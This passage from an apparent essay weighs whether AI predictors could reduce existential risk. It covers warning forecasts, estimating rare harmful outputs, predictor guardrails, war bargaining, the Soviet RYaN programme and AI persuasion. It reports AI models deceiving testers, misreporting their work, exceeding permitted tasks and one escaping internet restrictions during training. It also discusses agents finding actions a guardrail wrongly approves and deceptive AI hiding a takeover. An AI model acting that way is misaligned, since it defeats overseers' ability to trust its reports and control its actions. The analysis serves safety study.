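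An invented example shows how informative each forecast would be. Suppose 10% of new systems would cause a catastrophe, 60% of those could hide it from the cameras, and the predictor forecasts catastrophe for 1% of safe systems, either by mistake or because it predicts an unrelated war. Out of 10,000 systems, it would forecast catastrophe for 400 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 90 of the 9,000 safe ones, so 82% of its warnings would concern dangerous systems. Among the systems with a reassuring forecast, 6.3% would still be dangerous, compared with 10% of all systems.

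The method would catch only systems that can't or don't bother to keep the world looking good after they take over. Hubinger and colleagues thought such systems might account for a large part of the risk, though they were very unsure. The method might be enough for an AGI only slightly more capable than people. It would miss a patient system that behaved well until after the period the user had asked about. Asking about a longer period would help catch such a system but would also increase simulation risk.

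Simulation risk also weakens the assumption that nobody would fake footage of a catastrophe. If the predictor expects another hostile AI to exist by then, that AI might fake it to block a competitor, and the predictor might reproduce the fake. Such a false alarm is much less harmful than false reassurance, but it could make a careful developer stop while a careless one continues.

The developers also need a causal forecast, which compares the chance of ruin if they release the system with the chance if they cancel the release. A company might release a system early only because a rival was about to release something worse, and the ruin might then come from the rival's system. If the chance of ruin is 30% with the release and 28% without it, cancelling reduces the risk by only two percentage points.

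If the company cancels the deployment, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. Trust in the predictor would have to come from its record on smaller questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a newly released model will cause a serious security breach within three months.

### How capable must the predictor be, and would rivals listen?

A predictor doesn't always need to be as capable as the system it assesses. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make, but only if they know which player is the grandmaster. A safe AI and a dangerous one pretending to be safe may give the same answers in every test. If they do, even a more capable predictor can't distinguish them using those answers alone. It would need other evidence, such as how the developers trained each system or what is happening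 inside it.

Waiting for a more capable predictor could also be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers might be able to turn a powerful predictor into an AGI just by training a model to take actions that a human would approve of, using the predictor to forecast both the results of each action and whether the human would approve of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a weaker predictor might accidentally warn developers. If it were asked about a world with a deceptive superintelligence, it might imitate the deception so badly that the developers noticed. This could work only if predictors learn to imitate a deceptive AI before they can do it well enough to be dangerous. The researchers considered it very risky to provoke such an imitation on purpose.

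Hubinger and colleagues expected other developers to copy whatever approach the leader had shown to work, so rivals could probably ask a predictor about their own systems. But every developer with a dangerous system would have to stop. If there were five, and each had an independent 80% chance of getting a warning and obeying it, the chance that all five would stop is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Sharing warnings would help if the systems were similar, but a rival could easily argue that its own system was different.

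### Estimating rare failures from a small test

Ordinary safety tests can miss a dangerous behaviour because it is rare. Developers may test a model on a few thousand prompts, while users send popular models billions a day. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of finding one. A million user prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

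*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, estimates such failures before release. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 tries and otherwise refuses, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, but an ordinary test with one answer per prompt would probably record a pass.

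The researchers then estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They found that the highest elicitation probability, *p*, among *n* prompts roughly follows

−ln(−ln *p*) = *a* + *b* ln *n*,

where *a* and *b* are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of rare floods, gives reasons to expect this pattern.

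If the worst prompt's chance of producing the behaviour, *p*, is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *k* by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a 1-in-10,000 chance (*k* = 4) and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance (*k* = 3), the factor is 0.75. The formula then predicts *k* = 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000, or chances of about 0.6% and 2%.

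The researchers tested this on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

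Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than generating and judging whole answers. A smaller test with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when none of the instructions tested had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

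Later work measures these probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose 50 of the second model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and each is 10,000 times as likely to come from that model as from the original. The original model's rate is then 5% ÷ 10,000, or five in a million. Finding one harmful answer by testing the original directly would take about 200,000 answers. The paper also uses extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead searches for rare behaviour by varying the model's internal activity, because text is hard to change in small steps.

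The Anthropic team checked its forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the original test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, although attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails. And if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the forecast will understate the risk. These methods are therefore better suited to forecasting accidents than deliberate deception.

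### Checking one action at a time

Once an AI agent is deployed, LawZero's Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by checking each action the agent proposes, such as running a program or sending a payment. Under the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action breaks a safety rule under at least one of several interpretations. For example, a rule against harming customers might or might not forbid selling them a loan they can't afford, so the estimate would account for both readings.

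*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets the limit by comparing the odds of harm if the predictor answers to the odds if it doesn't. If answering would raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, the odds rise about tenfold. A guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would withhold the answer even though the risk was still small. This works best when doing nothing is safe. An agent running a power grid can't just stop whenever the predictor reports a high risk, so the designers would have to choose a cautious fallback action.

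A guardrail predicts whether a single action would cause harm, which is easier than forecasting what would happen across the whole world after release. A false alarm also blocks only one action instead of cancelling a product. But small risks add up. If a company's agents took a million actions a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, about ten of those actions would be harmful.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that an agent much smarter than its guardrail might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find jailbreaks. One remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable its answer is, so that the software can reject any action for which the answer is uncertain. His longer-term plan is to build the agent from the predictor, by asking which action is likely to achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal.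 No separate, smarter agent would then be looking for the predictor's mistakes.

LawZero's main 2026 result, a theorem about dangerous predictors, doesn't show how many harmful actions a working guardrail would catch or how many harmless ones it would block. Developers need both figures to decide whether the guardrail makes an agent safe enough to release.

### When tests did stop a release

OpenAI delayed or cancelled work on two models in 2026, and neither decision required a prediction of existential catastrophe. The first was GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling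 risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model on 3 September, but with stronger protections because it had reached that level.

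OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that it did worse than the previous model in two safety evaluations. The public reports didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how serious the results were.

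The new model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised. Cancelling the release was probably easier because customers also dislike an agent that misreports its work. A system that pleased every customer but would cause a disaster two years later would be much harder to cancel.

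A test result records what a model did in a particular situation, whereas a forecast gives the probability of something that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI still had to judge whether the model would behave similarly for users, because the tests mattered only if it would. That was a fairly small inference, since a model that misreports its work in tests will probably misreport it in ChatGPT too. Estimating the probability of a global catastrophe from the same tests would require many more assumptions about how people will use the model, what defences they will have and what other AI systems will do.

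Good test results are weaker evidence of safety than bad results are of danger, much as forecasts of a healthy world are weaker evidence than forecasts of ruin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can notice when they are being tested.

A check just before release can also come too late. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, still in training, got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. To prevent harm during training, developers would need a forecast before they train the model or give it tools, when they have less evidence about how it will behave.

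### How well do people forecast AI progress?

To have safeguards ready before a dangerous system exists, developers and governments need to know roughly when to expect it. Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In late 2025, experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, however, according to a note below the post. The model had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

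Forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for AI solving an open problem of that kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it.

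Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

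People who already expected fast progress did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
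| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some forecasters have expected faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later revised to 75%. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an earlier survey of experts about 32 AI milestones and concluded that, overall, the experts had got the pace about right.

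Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than other groups do. In a survey published in February 2026, they expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the superforecasters thought an early win would owe a lot to the benchmark's design. AI systems had roughly matched the superforecasters' score by July 2026.

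### One mistake or a faulty method?

The underestimates may all reflect one mistake, since surprises about AI tend to occur together. Suppose forecasters gave each of six results a 10% chance and all six happened. If the results were independent, the chance of this would be one in a million. If all six depended on the general pace of AI, it could be close to 10%. If the underestimates do reflect one mistake, there is no strong reason to expect the next mistake to be in the same direction.

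The other reading is that base rates work badly for AI, because a forecaster who relies on past progress will underestimate future progress whenever it speeds up. Todd says this happened to his forecasts in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour. In a year, that length will reach 3.3 hours if it doubles every seven months, or eight hours if it doubles every four. A forecast halfway between the two will be well short if the faster trend continues.

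Both readings could be partly right. A single increase in pace after 2024 would explain many of the errors and why forecasters did better on the older milestones. But the panel's forecasts on the programming test were too low even though the Forecasting Research Institute had published a paper on earlier underestimates about two months before the survey began. By spring 2026, though, the panel's members expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If their forecasts are still too low after that change, the case against base rates will be much stronger.

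AI forecasters have made the same mistake and don't yet solve the problem. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply for each question.

### What this means for safety thresholds

Developers shouldn't use a forecast date to decide when to start building safeguards unless they leave a large margin. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and a company starts work when it expects a dangerous capability in 12 months. If progress is 1.5 times as fast as expected, the capability will arrive after eight months, and the company will spend four months without the safeguard. To be ready in time, it would have to start when it expected the capability in 18 months.

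Measuring a model's abilities directly avoids some of this uncertainty, but the threshold still needs a margin because abilities can grow between tests. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and the company tests it every six, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the safeguards should start at about a third of the dangerous level.

A company also shouldn't wait to prepare safeguards until a dangerous capability is more likely than not. OpenAI raised its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, although the median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI analysed had given this only a 30% chance. A 30% chance is more than enough reason to prepare a safeguard if its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

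In August 2026, OpenAI followed a stricter rule and tightened security because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. Such a rule protects against underestimating the danger, but almost any capable model could trigger it if the tests were poor. A company that wanted fewer false alarms would have a reason to improve its tests, provided that an independent body decided when the evidence was good enough to rule out the danger.

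Raising every forecast about AI would be a poor correction, since forecasters overestimated how much it would help novices in the Active Site trial. A threshold based only on AI's score on the virology test would have triggered safeguards earlier than the laboratory results alone justified. Acting that early may be reasonable for a danger as large as an engineered pandemic, but developers should repeat such trials with newer models and raise or lower the threshold based on the results.

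## Could better prediction help rivals agree, or make war more likely?

If one developer cancels a dangerous release while its rivals carry on, the risk may hardly change. Rivals may need to reach an agreement to reduce that risk, or to avoid a nuclear war. Better forecasts could help them agree by giving both sides the same expectations of what will happen if they don't. But if only one side has a forecast, that side might use it to choose when to attack.

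### War as failed bargaining

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both could foresee the result, they would do better to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do this.

Suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100 to each of them, and the winner of a war would take all of it. If A has a probability *p* of winning and war costs each side 10, A can expect 100*p* − 10 from fighting, and B can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 10. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share is between

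100*p* − 10 and 100*p* + 10.

This bargaining range is 20 wide, which is the total cost of the war to both sides. Fearon showed that such a range exists whenever war is costly, the prize can be divided, and neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value.

The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about *p*. Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 40%. A will demand at least 60. B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will concede at most 50, and no division satisfies both. If both accepted a forecast that A had a 55% chance of winning, A would settle for as little as 45 and B would concede as much as 65, so they could agree on any share for A between 45 and 65.

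The two sides can reach a deal without fully accepting the forecast. A deal is possible as long as their estimates differ by less than 20 percentage points, so each side needs to move only slightly more than a third of the way towards the forecast. Even an inaccurate forecast can lead to a deal if both sides believe it, but the deal may not last. If A accepts 55 and later discovers that its chance of winning is 70%, it can expect 60 from fighting and has a reason to break the deal.

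Fearon argued that fully rational governments with the same information would make the same forecast. Real governments might disagree because war is complicated and their analysts reason badly about it, or because each side keeps secrets. An AI forecaster could help with bad reasoning just by analysing public information well, but secrets are harder to deal with.

Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. They couldn't prove this without revealing plans that depended on secrecy. Most European observers also expected Russia to win, so a forecaster that relied on public sources would probably have made the same mistake.

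Governments may also agree about who would win but misjudge each other's willingness to fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warning changed little, because Russia would have had the same reason to send it even if it intended to back down. Germany might have found a forecaster with a good record of predicting such decisions more believable than Russia.

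### What would make both sides trust one forecaster?

Forethought suggests that AI negotiation tools could process each side's private information while keeping it completely confidential. Both governments might submit military secrets to a system that released only a probability. But even that number could reveal something. If the forecast rose from 55% to 75% after A submitted its files, B would know that A had an important advantage and might start looking for it.

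A would also have a reason to exaggerate. In the territorial example, each percentage point added to the forecast moves the bargaining range by one point in A's favour, so both governments would gain by submitting misleading files or tampering with the system. The forecaster would need to verify their files, which might require inspections that neither side would allow.

Rival governments could more easily build trust in a forecasting system before a dispute begins. Both could choose several hundred questions about trade, elections and small conflicts, and check the system's forecasts against events over a few years. Each would probably also want its own engineers to examine the system and run a copy. China has little reason to trust an American company's model that it can't inspect, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

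The two sides could instead use separate forecasters and compare the results. If both systems gave A about a 55% chance, neither government could easily blame the other's engineers. But systems trained on much the same text might make the same error, and there are no recent wars between great powers to test them on.

### Agreements to slow AI development

The bargaining model can also describe two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The race takes the place of a war, and the prize is the advantage of getting there first. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each country thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, and each must use up resources worth 10 to race. Each would then demand at least 55 to agree not to race, and they can't both get that because the demands add up to 110.

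A forecaster could help without changing either country's mind about who is ahead. If it convinced both that accidents made racing more dangerous, raising the expected damage to 20 each, each would accept 45 and a deal would become possible. But experts and superforecasters have disagreed for years about the danger from AI, and nobody has a track record that could resolve the disagreement. Dividing the benefits would also be difficult, although the leader could offer money or access to its models.

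Better forecasts would not solve the other main problem Fearon identified, which is that a government may be unable to commit to an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence.

Suppose rivals A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war now would decide who gets both, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 30% chance of winning now, but its AI will raise that to 95% by next year. B can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from attacking now. If it waits, it can get at most 100, because A could offer it all of this year's prize but would be strong enough to take all of next year's. B therefore attacks. Both would do better if A gave B 70 each year, but nothing would stop A from breaking a promise to do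 so once it was stronger.

Both sides have the same forecast in this example, and the war happens because that forecast is accurate. If B had wrongly believed that A's chance would rise only to 40%, it would have expected to keep 50 next year, and any offer above 80 this year would have kept the peace. A government that learned from an accurate AI forecast that its rival was about to become much stronger could therefore start a war it would not have started without the forecast.

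Fearon noted that a rising power may have reason to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. For example, a country with a lead in AI might cap its computing power or share its best model. The other country would then need to check that it had done so. Forethought suggests that AI systems could inspect arms without leaking what they see, or even enforce some treaty terms. But it also warns that tools for making binding commitments could help governments make credible threats and extort concessions from each other.

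### When a better forecast rewards an attack

A private forecast can make war more likely even if it is well calibrated. Suppose two sides are in a dispute over something worth 100 and agree that A has a 55% chance of winning a war over it, but A doesn't know how much damage B expects from fighting. B will concede up to 65 if it expects damage of 10, and up to 85 if it expects damage of 30. A expects a net 45 from fighting.

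If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is the more fearful kind, A does best to demand 65, which B always accepts. Suppose A buys a forecaster that can partly distinguish the two kinds. Half the time it reports a 60% chance that B is fearful, and half the time 20%. When the forecast is 60%, demanding 85 is worth 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 45 = 69 on average, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war. The overall risk of war rises from zero to 20%. A perfect forecaster would bring it back to zero, because A would know exactly how much B would concede, but B would often get a worse deal.

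Prediction can also increase the advantage of attacking first. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 50% chance if B does, and war again costs each side 10. A needs at least 50 to stay at peace and B will concede at most 60, so the range of divisions that would keep the peace is only 10 wide. If better surveillance raises A's chance after a surprise attack to 75%, A needs 65 and the range disappears. Both would still prefer a peaceful division to a war, but neither could trust the other not to strike first.

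Both sides would lose far more than 10 in a nuclear war, so an attacker would normally need an enormous advantage to gain from starting one. It can't get such an advantage, usually because its enemy hides some nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. If the attacker could destroy all of those weapons, its own losses might be much smaller.

Finding mobile missile launchers is partly a prediction problem, because the attacker must work out where a launcher has gone since last detecting it. A launcher that can drive 40 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour. If one warhead could destroy launchers across 30 square kilometres, covering the whole area would take 42 warheads. A model that had learned the crew's habits and could narrow the area to a twentieth of that size would reduce the number to three.

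Small improvements in tracking can matter a lot when the attacker has to find every target. If it has an independent 80% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it has only an 11% chance of finding them all. Raising the chance for each to 98% raises the chance of finding all ten to 82%. The defender can respond by using a similar model to discover which of its own movements are predictable, then choosing routes at random.

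A belief that the enemy can find hidden weapons is dangerous even if it is false. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, only about 15% to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were normally at sea in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders probably had grave doubts about the safety of those too, because a spy ring had told them how successfully the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines.

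Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. He thought it more likely that this advantage shrinks the bargaining range, which makes other problems, such as bluffing and secrecy, harder to overcome. In 1914, for example, European leaders believed so strongly in attacking first that a few military preparations were enough to commit them to war.

### The Soviet programme to predict a nuclear attack

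From the late 1970s, Soviet leaders worried that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. Their intelligence service, the KGB, tried to predict one through a programme called RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". RYaN combined a computer model of the balance of power with a worldwide search for signs that an attack was coming.

The model's designers assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They used 40,000 weighted data points on the military, political and economic factors that they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and thought 70 percent would provide a desirable margin.

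The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, received a monthly report. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that the model soon produced "very unwelcome news", and the score had apparently begun to fall below 60 by 1981. The decline was alarming because the KGB also wanted the model to show when the Soviet Union had weakened so much that it might have grounds to attack first.

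A low score was poor evidence that the United States planned to attack. A few bad years for the Soviet economy could have lowered it from 62 to 58 without any change in American intentions. The KGB also couldn't learn from experience whether 60 was the right threshold, because no nuclear power had ever attacked another with nuclear weapons.

The search for warning signs had different faults. Historians know about it mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, and from East German files that Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published and discussed in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London office a list of 20 tasks, including checking stocks at blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. A 1984 catalogue listed 292 signs, some of them in the White House car park.

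Officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. Officials at headquarters were alarmed by the reports and demanded more, which Gordievsky called a vicious circle. Suppose an officer checks 20 signs in an ordinary week and four look alarming by chance, perhaps because officials are working late on a budget. A full report would show four alarming signs and 16 reassuring ones, but headquarters sees only the four. If it orders him to check 100 signs, it will receive about 20 alarming reports, even though alarming signs are no more common than before.

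Many of the signs were also things the Soviet side would do to prepare for war, such as slaughtering large numbers of cattle. Soviet and East German spies inside NATO, the Western military alliance, learned that its crisis procedures were meant to warn of a Soviet attack. This might have reassured their superiors, but they decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch an attack of its own. The surviving files suggest that nobody ranked the 292 signs by importance, and they don't show how many signs would have been enough to conclude that an attack was coming.

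### How dangerous was the crisis of 1983?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its officers practised releasing nuclear weapons. This time they used a new message format, and some American aircraft left their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams in which KGB headquarters reported an alert at American bases, which had not happened, and implied that a countdown to nuclear war might have begun.

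Some historians consider this the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while others think the danger was much smaller. In 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect a war, and dismissed Soviet warnings of one as propaganda. The 1990 review strongly disagreed, and said that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". The review also acknowledged that its evidence was incomplete and called its account a plausible interpretation.

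The East German files do not settle the argument. In the commentary by Schaefer and colleagues, Jones points to a meeting in August 1984 at which a senior KGB officer worried about false signs and called for "clear-headedness". The history blog Unredacted (2014) inferred from such concerns that RYaN had increased the danger of nuclear war. But East Germany began its own systematic collection only in 1985, and no RYaN report from November 1983 has been found.

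Fischer, a former CIA officer, thought Soviet leaders were nervous but not terrified. In a private conversation in 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. In May 1983, the foreign minister told the Politburo he didn't think the Americans would dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason. The last head of the KGB later dismissed RYaN as a kind of window dressing.

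The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, acknowledged that there was little Soviet evidence apart from Gordievsky's, but published documents suggesting that fear of war had reached the Politburo and the military's General Staff. In an earlier collection, it concluded that the Soviets were genuinely afraid but also putting on a show. These findings make it likely that the fear was real, but they don't show how close anyone came to ordering an attack.

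RYaN's effect is even harder to isolate, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe. Schaefer suggests that the programme may have deepened their fears and so encouraged the later Soviet move towards disarmament. If so, a bad forecasting system may have helped to end the rivalry after making it more dangerous.

The 1990 review recommended that analysts present a few competing explanations, with the probability of each and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. If American analysts in 1984 had given an 80% chance that the Soviet warnings were propaganda and a 20% chance that the fear was genuine, NATO should still have planned its exercises with the 20% chance in mind. Ignoring real fear might have led to war, while making an exercise less provocative would have had only minor drawbacks.

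### AI in nuclear warning

An AI system could repeat the mistakes of RYaN on a larger scale. It could monitor thousands of signs instead of 292, but developers would have no examples of a nuclear attack between great powers to train it on. Such attacks are also so unlikely that almost all its alarms would be false. If officials rewarded analysts or software only for finding threats, giving them more documents to read would lead them to report more threats.

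AI could also help leaders avoid launching in response to a false alarm. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to respond to a surprise attack. Software that interpreted radar signals in one minute instead of four would give them three more minutes to look for an innocent explanation. But if the armed forces used the extra time to launch sooner, the danger could increase.

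There is little evidence about which effect would be larger. The experts and superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear survey expected limits on AI in nuclear command systems to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured the effects of such systems.

### Choosing arguments that persuade

Hubinger and colleagues suggested using a predictor to find the arguments most likely to make AI developers slow down. The predictor would forecast how each person would react to each message. Recent AI systems have been very persuasive even without a separate search like this.

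The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

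The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
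| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

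AI was also better at getting people to donate. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A temporary change of opinion might be enough to get a treaty signed, but a pause in AI development would need support for much longer.

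The leaders of AI companies would also be a harder audience than paid survey participants. They know the arguments, have advisers, and could lose billions of dollars by slowing down. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The experiments involved strangers, so they don't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a colleague an executive has trusted for years.

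A more serious objection is that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers restricted it, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner was making things up. A developer who used such a system to argue for a pause could easily spread false claims by accident, and a rival could use the same system to argue that a pause was unnecessary.

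AI persuasion could also help a small group gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the richest governments, companies and campaigns may get the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could decide which positions the systems argue for. An AI with its own aims might persuade the people responsible for checking it. But the researchers also think cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer opponents, and accurate information could leave people better informed.

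A developer could reduce these dangers by checking every claim, disclosing that an AI helped write the message, and letting the other side's AI respond. But using a predictor to persuade would make it less useful as a neutral forecaster. If Beijing learned that Washington had used a system to find the messages most likely to win concessions from China, it would have good reason to reject that system's forecast of who would win a war.

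## Could predictive models speed up protective technology or pay for safety work?

Developing protective technology and earning money for safety work don't require a rival's agreement. But both reduce existential risk only indirectly, because somebody must still turn a prediction into a working vaccine or spend the profits well. Narrow biological models can already reduce the laboratory work needed to study new viral variants. A few traders have made money with AI forecasters, but the known sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI.

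### How ranking saves experiments

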